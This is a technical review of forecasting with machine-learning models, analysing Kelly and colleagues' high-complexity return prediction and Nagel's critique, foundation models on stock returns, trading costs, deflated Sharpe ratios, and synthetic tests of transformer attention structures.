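A high error on new data can mean that a model fitted noise, relied on a relationship that ended or failed to learn a real one. An average score does not show which of these happened. Zeng and colleagues' test with longer input windows comes closer to identifying the cause, because only the extra inputs can have raised the error. The test on shuffled exchange rates suggests instead that the transformers missed a real dependency, since they did not use the latest value.

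Equal scores are no more informative, since both models may rely on the same proxy and fail together once it stops working. Most of the nine standard data sets cover only one to three years, so a relationship has little time to end between training and testing. Shchur and colleagues test most tasks at several successive dates, up to 20, but average the results, so a few bad forecasts around a sudden change have little effect on a model's rank.

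Their seven domains also leave out financial markets, where noise makes up far more of the target. Recognising common cycles can greatly improve a model's forecasts of retail sales or electricity demand, but daily share returns have hardly any such cycles. A high rank on the seven domains is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell signal from noise in financial markets.

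## What happens with financial returns, where the signal is weakest?

On financial returns, forecasting models rarely beat a constant forecast in squared error, and most do worse. Some still make money in tests on past data, but this does not prove that they learned a lasting relationship, because the profit can arise mechanically or by luck. Trading costs can also wipe it out.

### Why returns are the hard case

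If investors could tell that shares would rise next month, they would buy now and the price would rise at once. This competition leaves little for a model to find. The records are also short, with only 1,140 monthly returns on the US stock market from 1926 to 2020, and the relationships behind them change, as those involving interest rates did in 1951.

Suppose the best possible monthly forecast has a correlation of ρ = 0.1 with returns, or an R² of 1%. By Garcia and Remy's overfitting formula, the forecasts from a least-squares regression with 15 inputs would have a correlation of 0.66 with that best forecast after 1,140 months of training, but only 0.26 after 120.

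Weak forecasts can still be worth money. Take an investor whose position each month is proportional to the best forecast. If returns have variance 1 and the forecasts follow a normal distribution around zero, the average profit is ρ² and its standard deviation is √(ρ² + ρ⁴). The Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average excess return divided by its volatility, is then

ρ/√(1 + ρ²)

per month, or almost exactly ρ. Multiplying by √12 converts it to a yearly figure, so ρ = 0.1 gives about 0.34. Holding the whole US stock market has earned roughly 0.4 over the long run.

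Forecasts with a negative out-of-sample R² can also support a profitable strategy. If the investor's forecasts are all five times too large, the squared error rises from 0.99 to 1.15 and the R² falls to −15%. The positions are also five times larger, so profit and volatility grow in proportion and the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.34.

### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) forecast the next month's return on the US stock market from the previous month's return and 14 standard predictors from earlier research, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. They turned these 15 inputs into as many as 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs, with fixed random weights. They then used a regression to estimate one coefficient per feature. This is a two-layer neural network in which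 only the second layer is trained. In the most striking version, they re-estimated the coefficients every month from only the previous 12 months of data.

With 1,000 coefficients for every month of data, many sets of coefficients fit the training returns exactly, and the regression picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as in the earlier example with 20,000 inputs. Kelly and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a market-timing strategy keeps improving as the model grows beyond the number of observations, and they advise analysts to use the largest model they can compute. More features approximate the unknown relationship more closely, while the preference for small coefficients keeps the forecasts from swinging wildly. The proof assumes that predictive power is spread evenly across the features on average.

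The results seemed to support this. The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio exceeded that of holding the market by up to about 0.47, with a t-statistic near 3, although most models had an out-of-sample R² far below zero. The strategy also reduced its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. In the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the large model and the same pattern for bonds, commodities and currencies. Kelly also works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar methods.

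Economists found this surprising because most of the predictors move slowly. The ratio of dividends to prices may barely change in a year, so 12 months of data seem far too few to learn how it relates to returns.

### What the forecast consists of

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that the large model forecasts well for a reason unrelated to learning. Let r be the list of 12 returns in the training window, Z the 12 × 12,000 table of features that preceded them, and z the features of the current month. The smallest coefficients that fit the training returns exactly are

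b̂ = Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹r

and multiplying them by the current features gives the forecast:

r̂ = z′b̂ = w′r, with w′ = z′Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹

The forecast is thus a weighted sum of the last 12 returns. The 12 numbers in z′Z′ measure how similar the current month's features are to those of each past month. ZZ′ contains the similarities among the past months, and its inverse corrects for months that resemble one another. Both depend only on the features, so the returns in the window don't influence their own weights.

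The thousands of features also reduce to something simple. As their number grows, the similarity between two months approaches

exp(−2d²)

where d² is the sum of the squared differences between the two months' values of the original 15 inputs. Identical months have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0.

Suppose there are only two past months. The current month has a similarity of 0.6 to last month and 0.4 to the month before, and those two have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. The formula then gives last month a weight of 0.56 and the month before a weight of 0.06. Because the inputs move slowly, the latest month is usually the most similar and gets the most weight. This produces a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen.

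Suppose the inputs become more volatile, so that every squared distance doubles. This squares each similarity, giving 0.36, 0.16 and 0.36, and the weights fall to 0.35 and 0.03. If the market rose 2% in both months, the forecast is 1.25% in the calm case and 0.76% in the volatile one. The strategy also cuts its position when the inputs become volatile, which often happens around recessions. Nagel attributes the well-timed sales before recessions to this mechanism rather than to foresight.

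With decades of training data, the same method would sensibly average the returns that followed past months resembling the present. When it has only 12 months, there are few candidates other than the most recent months.

Kelly and colleagues also rescale each feature by its volatility within the window, a step the similarity formula does not cover. Nagel found that adding a constant to the similarities, proportional to their average, closely reproduces the rescaled model. The correlation with the large model was 0.99 for the weights on the latest return and 0.93 for the forecasts.

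Nagel then replaced the model with a rule that needs no regression. It averages the last 12 returns with weights that fall steadily from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides by the average variance of the inputs. This rule earned slightly more per unit of risk than the large model, and accounting for it removed about two-thirds of the large model's return beyond the market's. The remainder was not statistically significant. Nearly all the gains came before the 1970s.

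Elmore and Strauss (2025) reach a similar conclusion for models with a large ridge penalty. Such a model's forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with a plain average of the last 12 months' returns.

### Tests on altered data

A model that learns momentum from the data should stop using it when the data no longer contain it. Nagel tested this by adding random shocks to the actual returns and reversing 20% of each shock in each of the next two months, so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The rest of the method stayed the same.

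In another test, Nagel altered the inputs instead. Nagel estimated how strongly each input persisted from month to month, then rebuilt it after randomly flipping the sign of each month's unexpected change. This removes most of the information about returns in the direction of an input's movements, but preserves its persistence and the size of its movements. A model that had learned from the inputs should lose most of its profit.

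The table gives the information ratio, which is the Sharpe ratio of the profit that market exposure does not explain.

| Data | 12,000 features | Similarity formula | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and inputs | 0.255 | 0.306 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 | −0.185 | −0.432 |
| Inputs with random signs | 0.228 | 0.278 | 0.388 |

When returns reversed, the large model kept buying after rises and lost money. It kept most of its profit when the inputs had lost most of their information. Both results fit the view that the strategy comes from the formula rather than the training returns.

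The loss on reversing returns arises partly because no method could reliably detect the reversal from 12 months of data. The shocks give the altered returns correlations of about −0.12 and −0.15 with those of the previous two months, while an estimate from 12 months has a standard error of about 0.29. But Nagel made the reversal just strong enough to outweigh the market's actual momentum, so a model with 12 months of data could not have detected that momentum either.

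The test with random signs is not conclusive, because the size of an input's movements could itself help to predict returns. The volatility timing would then be useful, but that would not show that the model had learned it.

Kelly and Malamud got a different result from a similar test. They replaced the inputs with artificial series that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility, and the strategy no longer performed well. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the volatility timing from the strategy, so the failure doesn't show whether the real inputs were informative.

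### How much twelve months can teach

Nagel also calculated how well the method could do if Kelly and colleagues' account were true. Suppose returns depend on 12,000 unrelated features of similar importance. With twelve months of data, the method can learn about only 12 directions in a 12,000-dimensional space, and these contain on average 0.1% of the sum of squared coefficients. Even if returns contained no noise, the strategy would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.10. With the amount of noise that Kelly and colleagues assume in their own theoretical example, the ratio would be about 0.017. Kelly and colleagues report about 0.30 for this setting.

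Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent challenges have little bearing on either the theory or the empirical findings. They argue this partly by distinguishing nominal complexity, the number of features per observation, from effective complexity, the number of parameters the model uses after shrinkage. Kilic (2025), in the US Federal Reserve Board study *Virtue or Mirage?*, summarises the rest of their argument as the claim that large models do well when the signal lies mostly in the few directions in which the features vary most.

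This is a fair objection to the calculation with 12,000 unrelated features, since the real ones all derive from 15 series, but learning from 12 months would still work poorly. Even in the most favourable case, where the whole signal lies in one known direction and ρ is 0.1, the slope estimated from 12 months would have the wrong sign more than a third of the time, and the strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio would be about 0.1 instead of 0.34. Reaching 0.3 would take a best possible R² of about 3% a month. The disputed lower bound of 9% or 19% from Chen and colleagues' work on limits to learning, which Kelly and Malamud co-wrote, would allow that, but the signal would still have to lie in a direction the analyst already knew.

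Another dispute concerns how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. According to Kilic, Buncic showed that performance rose steadily with model size because of the combination of two choices. The researchers left the constant term out of the regression, and they calculated performance separately for each random draw of features before averaging. When Buncic added the constant and averaged the forecasts first, smaller models often did best. Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging forecasts from many small models also creates a large model.

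Nagel does not reject large models in general. A related method by Kelly, Malamud and others for choosing among individual stocks does better with 360 months of data than with 12, as one would expect if it were learning. By contrast, the market-timing strategy does better with 12 months than with longer windows.

### Exchange rates

Exchange rates are a hard test because few models beat a forecast of no change. Kilic applied the method, with 12,000 features, to monthly changes in eight currencies against the US dollar. The inputs were either differences between countries in money supply, interest rates, inflation and industrial output, or the variables that central banks consider when they set interest rates. Training windows were 12, 60 or 120 months long.

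With the shortest training window, the large model's squared error was up to 97% lower than that of ordinary least squares. That is a weak benchmark, because least squares with seven inputs and 12 observations mostly fits noise. The large model was significantly better than the no-change forecast for only three currencies (the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen) when it used the central-bank variables, and only for the yen when it used the others. Its average R² across currencies was below zero for every training window and ridge penalty strength.

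Trading results looked better at first. With 120 months of training, a strategy across all eight currencies had a Sharpe ratio of almost 0.40. Once Kilic added a constant term to the regression, the profit was no longer statistically significant. A currency that falls against the dollar over many years has a negative average change, and a regression without a constant can only capture that through the coefficients on its inputs. The strategy then profits from the long-run drift, but the coefficients make it look as if interest rates or inflation predict the currency. The inputs are standing in for the drift, which is the same kind of problem as the six-minute delay in the valve example.

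Kilic also used Kelly and colleagues' theory to estimate how much signal each feature contained, and the result was indistinguishable from zero. A signal that weak calls for a penalty at least a trillion times the one for stocks, which amounts to always forecasting no change. These results are evidence against the claim that large models work for currencies in general, although Kilic tested only two sets of economic variables and other inputs might contain more signal.

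### Foundation models on stock returns

If 12 months are too few, a model trained on many thousands of series might do better. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested this in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (revised November 2026), using daily stock returns from 94 countries and regions between 1990 and 2023. Each model forecast a stock's next daily return from that stock's last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns.

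The researchers used two families of foundation models, Chronos and TimesFM, in three ways. Zero-shot models ran as released. Fine-tuned models started from the released weights and trained further on financial data. Finance-trained models started from random weights and trained only on financial data. The main benchmark was CatBoost, a decision-tree method. Each year from 2001 to 2023, they retrained every model except the zero-shot ones on data up to the end of the previous year.

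To measure economic value, they ranked US stocks by forecast every day, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth, with equal amounts in each stock. The table shows the results for the 512-day window, before trading costs. The R² compares each model with a forecast of zero.

| Model | Out-of-sample R² | Correct direction | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
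| Chronos, zero-shot | −1.37% | 51.0% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, finance-trained | −0.59% | 51.4% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | −2.80% | 49.8% | −1.5% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79% | 50.0% | −4.1% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, finance-trained | −14.75% | 51.1% | 30.1% | 3.61 |

None of these models beat a forecast of zero in squared error. Several still ranked stocks well enough to make large profits before costs, because a portfolio of hundreds of stocks averages out most of the noise in individual stocks.

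The finance-trained models were smaller than the released ones, with 46 million parameters against 710 million for Chronos, yet produced far higher returns. Fine-tuning did not bring the released models level, and at 512 days it made Chronos worse. The researchers used the settings that the models' developers recommend, so other settings might work better. The released models' pre-training data may also have included some of the test period, an advantage that would make their weak results stronger evidence against them.

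In the shortest window, with only five days of returns, zero-shot Chronos had an R² of −47% and a Sharpe ratio of −3.99. A model with no information would have had a Sharpe ratio near zero before costs, so Chronos ranked stocks informatively but in the wrong order. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that this likely happened because it extrapolated recent returns, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. Extrapolation works for many of the series on which such models train, but for stocks it is a spurious dependency learned from other data.

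Not every released model failed. Toto, another foundation model, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 at 512 days without any further training, even though its R² was −111%.

More training data helped TimesFM in particular. When Rahimikia and colleagues added returns from all countries and monthly data on company characteristics, bringing the total to 1.7 billion observations, its Sharpe ratio rose from 3.61 to 7.62, above CatBoost's. Replacing the company data with the same quantity of artificial curves with no financial content gave almost the same ratio, 7.07. The gain therefore seems to come more from the amount and variety of training data than from the information about stocks in the company data.

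### What trading costs remove

Sharpe ratios of 6 or 7 would be extraordinary for a strategy an investor could carry out. The profits came overwhelmingly from small companies. CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of stocks and 0.16 among the largest. The corresponding ratios for Chronos trained on financial data were 10.99 and 0.82.

Small stocks are expensive to trade and hard to borrow for short selling, so some of their apparent predictability may not be tradable. Buyers pay a slightly higher price than sellers receive, and the last recorded price of the day can be either one. If a stock's last trade is at the buyers' price one day and the sellers' price the next, its recorded price falls even though its value has not changed. A model could learn this pattern as a reversal, but no investor could profit from it. Rahimikia and colleagues do not separate the possible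 causes of the predictability.

They do test the effect of costs by charging every position a fixed percentage each day. At 0.2%, the charge totals 50.4% over 252 trading days, more than CatBoost's 47.0% return. The table gives the Sharpe ratios for the 512-day window. Under mixed costs, the daily charge is about 0.11% for larger companies and 0.21% for smaller ones.

| Model | No costs | 0.2% a day | 0.4% a day | Mixed costs |
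|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | −0.47 | −7.32 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, finance-trained | 5.42 | −2.00 | −9.42 | −1.34 |
| TimesFM, with company data | 7.62 | −0.07 | −7.75 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM, with artificial data | 7.07 | 0.06 | −6.95 | 0.71 |

This method overstates the cost of positions held from one day to the next, since investors pay trading costs only when they buy or sell. It also omits the fee for borrowing shares. A strategy that traded less often, or only when the forecast was strong enough to cover the cost, might keep more of the profit.

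Profits also shrank towards the end of the test period for every type of model, as one would expect if the patterns were real but other investors gradually learned to exploit them.

### The best of many strategies

Researchers who try many strategies and report the best create false discoveries, just as they do when they tune forecasters to a public benchmark. Suppose someone tests 100 unrelated, worthless strategies on one year of daily data. Each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the measured ratio varies by chance. The average of 252 daily returns has a standard error equal to their standard deviation divided by √252. The yearly Sharpe ratio is that average divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by √252, so its standard error is about 1. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is about 2.5 on average, so the best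 of these strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5.

A longer record reduces the problem, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of years. The table shows the expected Sharpe ratio of the best strategy when all are worthless.

| Strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
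| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

Luck of this kind cannot account for the foundation-model study's results before costs, since a Sharpe ratio of 6.39 over 23 years is about 31 standard errors from zero. Luck is harder to rule out in the market-timing dispute. A t-statistic is the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, and the best of 100 worthless strategies has a t-statistic of about 2.5 however long the record. The strategy of Kelly and colleagues had a t-statistic near 3. Nobody knows how many attempts preceded it, since earlier researchers had already studied its 14 standard predictors on much of the same market history. Nagel calls the success of volatility-timed momentum a coincidence, and such coincidences become likely when many people search the same record.

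The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects for the number of attempts. It first estimates the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce from N strategies:

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − g)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + gΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here V is the variance of the measured Sharpe ratios across the strategies, g is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ gives the value below which a standard normal variable falls with the stated probability. It then compares the winner's measured ratio, SR, with that threshold:

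DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀)√(n − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)SR²/4))

In this formula, n is the number of returns, s is their skewness, and k is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. All Sharpe ratios are per day if the returns are daily. The denominator accounts for the greater uncertainty in the Sharpe ratios of strategies that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot. Despite its name, the result is a probability, roughly the confidence that the winner's true Sharpe ratio exceeds what luck would produce.

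The best of the 100 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5, or 0.157 a day, just below the threshold of 0.159. With normally distributed returns, its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.49, so the result is no better than we would expect from luck. If it had been the only strategy tried, the threshold would be zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be 0.99. After 100 attempts, the best strategy would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to reach a deflated ratio of 0.95.

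The correction depends on an accurate count of the attempts. A hundred versions of one strategy are not independent attempts. If their results are correlated at 0.9, V falls to a tenth of its value and the threshold drops from 2.5 to about 0.8 a year. The formula leaves out attempts that a researcher discarded without recording them, or that other researchers made on the same data.

Testing the winning strategy on a year of new data avoids the need to count how many strategies the researcher tried, because a worthless strategy has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero in that year regardless. This works only once, since a researcher who uses that year's data to choose among several strategies is selecting again.

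## Does added structure help when the true dependencies are known?

Built-in structure helps a transformer most when it matches the true dependencies exactly and the signal is weak. A transformer that has to find the structure in noisy data gains much less, and a penalised linear regression often forecasts better. The evidence comes from synthetic data, where researchers know which inputs matter because they write the rule that generates the series.

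### What researchers can measure on synthetic data

Because Garcia and Remy generate their own data, they can score each forecast against Ỹ, the best possible forecast, instead of against noisy outcomes. In one of their tests at ρ = 0.05, a linear model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.305 with Ỹ, and the transformer's had 0.141. Against the outcomes, both correlations would be 20 times smaller, at 0.015 and 0.007. With 15,000 test values, such a correlation varies by about 0.008 by chance, so a test against outcomes could easily miss the difference between the two models.

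*SynTSBench* (2025), a set of synthetic forecasting tests, builds each series by adding a predictable part and an unpredictable part. The lowest error any model could reach can therefore be calculated, and it is zero for a pattern without noise.

The drawback of synthetic data is that the researcher chooses the rule that generates it. A rule with a few linear effects favours a linear method, and one with interactions favours a neural network. Tests on such data show which structure suits each kind of dependency, but not how common each kind is in real data.

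### What each kind of structure assumes

An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a model prefer some patterns before it sees any data. Patches, for example, assume that neighbouring values belong together. Forootani and Khosravi (2026), in *Compact transformer variants for synthetic time series forecasting*, calculate what a model can gain if it replaces each patch of p values with their average. Independent noise with variance σ² shrinks to σ²/p, but the average also blurs the signal. If the signal changes by at most g per step and p is odd, the expected squared error at the centre of the patch is at most

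g²p²/16 + σ²/p

With σ² = 1 and g = 0.1, this limit is 0.34 for patches of three values, 0.16 for nine and 0.43 for 25. PatchTST, however, multiplies its patches by a learned matrix, which can average the values but can also pick up noise.

Decomposition assumes that slow and fast movements follow different rules and that a moving average can separate them. Autoformer uses a moving average over k steps as the trend, forecasts it with a linear map, and applies attention to the remainder. Forootani and Khosravi show that the noise variance in the trend falls to σ²/k. But the two parts still add up to the original series, so the rest of the noise is in the remainder. With k = 3, the trend has a third of the noise variance and the remainder has two-thirds.

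Some forecasters apply attention separately over time and over series. One block compares the days within each series, and the next compares the series on each day. With ten series and ten days, this takes 2,000 comparisons, while comparing every value with every other would take 10,000. The design assumes that the model can reach any useful value by combining a step through time with a step across series.

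Sparse attention assumes that only a few inputs matter. *PhysAttNet* (2026), a forecaster for industrial and astrophysical data, makes this assumption explicit, on the grounds that the precursors of a solar flare carry more information than background fluctuations. It penalizes the average absolute attention weight. This can work only if the weights don't come from an ordinary softmax, because softmax weights always sum to one, which would make the penalty constant.

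Many sparse designs were developed to reduce computation rather than noise. *Accurate and Efficient Multi-Channel Time Series Forecasting via Sparse Attention Mechanism* (2026) traces them to the amount of computation full attention requires, which grows with the square of the sequence length. Informer, for example, runs full attention only for the queries whose highest score exceeds their average score by the most.

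Forootani and Khosravi also analyse a version that keeps only the u highest-scoring of L tokens. If every kept score exceeds every dropped one by at least Δ, dropping the rest changes the output by at most 2V(L − u)/u · e^(−Δ), where V is the length of the longest value vector. When 5 of 96 tokens are kept, this bound is about 0.25V for Δ = 5. For Δ = 2 it is 4.9V, which is uninformative because the change can never exceed 2V. Noise tends to shrink the gap between scores, so the guarantee is weakest on noisy data, where forecasters need it most.

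### Five dependencies with known answers

Garcia and Remy's basic set-up is the one behind the regression example, with ten series, twenty features, a ten-day window and 2,500 training days. Every input was an independent draw from a normal distribution, ten of the twenty features had no effect on the target, and the test period lasted 1,500 days. They tested five dependencies one at a time:

- **Linear:** the target depends on the latest values of its own series' features.
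- **Lagged:** it depends on the previous day's values of those features.
- **Cross-series:** it depends on the latest features of other series, chosen at random.
- **Interaction:** it depends on one feature multiplied by the sign of another, in the same series on the same day.
- **Lagged cross-series:** it depends on the previous day's features of other series.

Their transformer alternates attention over time and over series, with two blocks of each. They compared it with three fitted models that read all 2,000 numbers in the window as one flat list. The Lasso is a linear regression with an L1 penalty, boosting adds up many small decision trees, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain four-layer neural network. The table gives the correlation between each model's forecasts and Ỹ. The last row is for data that combine all five dependencies.

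| Dependency | Best baseline, ρ = 0.05 | Transformer, ρ = 0.05 | Best baseline, ρ = 0.2 | Transformer, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.305 (Lasso) | 0.141 | 0.940 (Lasso) | 0.336 |
| Lagged | 0.315 (Lasso) | 0.087 | 0.960 (Lasso) | 0.331 |
| Cross-series | 0.047 (Lasso) | 0.050 | 0.288 (Lasso) | 0.218 |
| Interaction | about 0 | 0.051 | about 0 | 0.235 |
| Lagged cross-series | 0.037 (MLP) | −0.008 | 0.188 (Lasso) | 0.005 |
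| All five | 0.103 (Lasso) | 0.065 | 0.605 (Lasso) | 0.225 |

Garcia and Remy tested each dependency at five signal strengths, from ρ = 0.02 to ρ = 0.5. They conclude that transformers can outperform standard baselines across a wide range of settings, but the Lasso had the highest score in 13 of the 25 tests, including every test of the lagged dependency. The transformer won nine, five of them on the interaction, and the MLP won three.

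The Lasso did well on linear and lagged effects because its assumptions match the data. It uses one set of coefficients for all ten series, so 2,500 days provide 25,000 examples. If ten inputs share the signal equally at ρ = 0.1, each has a true coefficient of about 0.032, five times the typical estimation error. At ρ = 0.02, the coefficient and the error are about equal, and the Lasso's score on the linear effect drops to 0.038. The transformer scored slightly higher, at 0.045, but the difference could be due to chance.

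Sharing coefficients hurts the Lasso when the useful series differ between targets. With ten targets and ten possible shifts between series, the best shared coefficients would reach a correlation of only about 0.44 with Ỹ. The Lasso scored 0.435 at ρ = 0.5, and the transformer 0.589. Garcia and Remy did not test a separate Lasso for each target, which could represent every link exactly. Each true coefficient would be about nine times its estimation error, so this version would probably beat the transformer at that signal strength.

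The transformer's advantage is clearer on the interaction. A feature multiplied by the sign of another has no correlation with either feature alone, so a linear model can't detect it. Boosting and the MLP could represent it, but they had to find the right pair among about four million. The transformer's feed-forward layers process the twenty features of one series and day together, which leaves 380 pairs, and they use the same weights for every series and day. The advantage may come from how the transformer groups its inputs rather than from attention. Training a small network on the same groups of twenty features would test this.

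On the lagged cross-series dependency, the transformer scored 0.029 even at ρ = 0.5, where the Lasso scored 0.460. Garcia and Remy do not explain the failure. In principle, one block could bring the previous day's values into the latest token, and the next block could pass them to the target series. Neither step reduces the error much without the other, which may be why training did not find the combination.

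When all five dependencies were present, each had two useful features. A model that captured the linear and lagged effects perfectly and missed the rest would score about √(2/5), or 0.63. The Lasso came close, scoring 0.605 at ρ = 0.2. The transformer weakly captured four dependencies, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.16, and almost entirely missed the lagged cross-series one. Its breadth would be useful to someone who doesn't know which dependencies to expect, but its total score was little more than a third of the Lasso's.

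### Learning which weights to drop

If only the previous day matters, the ideal time attention puts all its weight on that day. If two lags matter equally, it gives each half. A mixture of dependencies may need weight in many places, so a fixed sparse pattern can do harm. Garcia and Remy therefore let the data decide how many weights to keep, using this procedure during training:

1. The layer computes the usual scores, QKᵀ/√d, and blocks attention to future days.
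2. It turns the scores into weights with a softmax and averages the weights over all the windows in the batch.
3. In each row of the averaged matrix, it finds the largest weight, M.
4. It marks every weight in the row that is smaller than 0.1 × M.
5. It sets the scores at the marked positions to minus infinity in every window and applies the softmax again, which removes those positions.
6. It uses the new weights to average the value vectors.

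Suppose a row has average weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02. The threshold is 0.06, so the rule removes the last two and redistributes their combined 0.05 among the other three. If all ten days in a window have equal weights, the rule removes none. Garcia and Remy preferred this rule to keeping a fixed number of weights, which would have meant assuming they already knew how many inputs matter.

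Because the rule averages weights over windows, it can delete a link that matters only occasionally. If a day has a weight of 0.9 in one window out of twenty and zero in the rest, its average is 0.045, and the rule removes it whenever another day averages more than 0.45. The rule also relies on the weights the model has already learned. If noise has caused the model to attend to the wrong day, removing the smaller weights makes the mistake worse.

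Garcia and Remy tested the rule on a smaller transformer with one block of each type and one attention head per block. They compared ordinary attention, learned sparsity and a version whose time attention could use only the correct lag. They generated 90 new data sets for each comparison. The table gives the average correlation with Ỹ when only the previous day matters.

| ρ | Ordinary attention | Learned sparsity | Correct mask |
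|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| 0.03 | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.456 | 0.469 |

At ρ = 0.015, the correct mask raised the score by 0.079, while learned sparsity raised it by only 0.008. The gain from learned sparsity was statistically significant at ρ = 0.015 (p = 0.028) but not at ρ = 0.03 (p = 0.126). At ρ = 0.1, ordinary attention learned nearly all it needed about the lag, so even the correct mask added little.

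Learned sparsity also gave small gains on cross-series links, from 0.012 to 0.019 at ρ = 0.015. It did not help with linear effects, where the score fell from 0.135 to 0.120, also at ρ = 0.015. For linear effects, the useful values belong to the latest day and reach the output through the residual connection, so the time attention would ideally add nothing. The sparsity rule prevents this because it always keeps at least one weight in each row. On the mixture, learned sparsity made no difference at the two lower signal strengths. At ρ = 0.1 the score fell from 0.243 to 0.231. The test was one-sided, for gains only, so the p-value of 0.953 suggests that the loss was real.

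An example from Garcia and Remy, using data with ρ = 0.03, shows why the gains were small. From the third day of the window onwards, the previous day received 57% to 75% of the weight. The latest day, which was useless, still received 21% to 25%, well above the threshold of 0.1. A higher threshold might have removed it, but they used the same value throughout and did not tune it.

### Simpler models on the same dependency

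Making the transformer smaller seems to have helped more than making its attention sparse. On the lagged dependency at ρ = 0.1, the larger transformer scored 0.181 and the smaller one with ordinary attention scored 0.455. On the linear effect, they scored 0.212 and 0.538. Garcia and Remy do not discuss this difference, and the comparison is valid only if both experiments used the same data settings, as the paper implies.

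Even with the correct mask, the transformer left most of the signal unused when ρ was small. If the ten series share the same coefficients, as the Lasso's near-perfect scores suggest, a regression on the twenty lagged features of each target's own series would have 25,000 examples for 20 inputs. By the regression formula, it would score about 0.47 at ρ = 0.015, five times the transformer's score with the correct mask. The mask restricts which days are compared, but the transformer still has to learn which features matter, ignore the other nine series, and avoid fitting noise in its feed-forward layers.

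These data are also simpler than most real series. The inputs are stationary and independent of each other, so no neighbouring lag can stand in for the true one and no relationship ends after training. The tests therefore cover only one kind of spurious dependency, chance fits to noise. The useful day is the same in every window, so a fixed table of weights would do as well as attention weights that vary by window. Independent inputs make a wrong lag easy to detect, because using it loses the whole signal. If neighbouring lags were strongly correlated, as in the valve example, a rule that keeps the largest weights could easily keep the wrong lag.

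### Added complexity on waves and trends

In the preprint *Synthetic Time Series Forecasting with Transformer Architectures* (2025), Forootani and Khosravi tested added structure on ten simple 500-step curves, including sine waves, polynomials, exponential growth and a single bump. They forecast each curve with and without noise, which combined random errors, changes in amplitude and occasional shifts in time. They rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1.

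They built three versions each of PatchTST, Informer and Autoformer. The Minimal and Standard versions have only an encoder, while the Full version adds a decoder, a second network that builds the forecast from the encoder's output. All are tiny, with vectors of length 8. They tested five window lengths and five horizons, with 1,500 runs for each family. The table gives the lowest root mean squared error that each family reached on the noisy curves.

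| Curve | PatchTST | Informer | Autoformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.1015 | 0.0832 | 0.0064 |
| Exponential growth | 0.0782 | 0.0597 | 0.0072 |
| Cubic | 0.0357 | 0.0290 | 0.0033 |
| Wave with a rising trend | 0.0216 | 0.0172 | 0.0138 |
| Slowly growing wave | 0.0076 | 0.0093 | 0.0074 |
| Sine wave | 0.0364 | 0.0368 | 0.0358 |
| Long sine wave | 0.0374 | 0.0375 | 0.0367 |
| Fading wave | 0.0447 | 0.0448 | 0.0444 |
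| Wave with changing height | 0.0338 | 0.0379 | 0.0392 |
| Single bump | 0.0607 | 0.0589 | 0.0591 |

Forootani and Khosravi name the Standard PatchTST as the best model overall, but Autoformer had the lowest error on eight of the ten clean curves and eight of the ten noisy ones. On noisy data, the Minimal Autoformer's average error over all curves was between 0.028 and 0.056, compared with 0.052 to 0.085 for the Standard PatchTST. The PatchTST results also probably contain copying errors, since the figures for the bump and the slowly growing wave are the same to four decimals with and without noise.

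Autoformer had a large lead only on the quadratic, cubic and exponential curves. These keep rising, and Autoformer's linear path for the trend can follow them. On the sine waves, the three families differed by less than 3%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a wave between −1 and 1 becomes about 0.04 after rescaling, so all three were already about as accurate as the noise allows. Their errors of about 0.036 are slightly below that level, as expected when researchers report the best of 75 runs.

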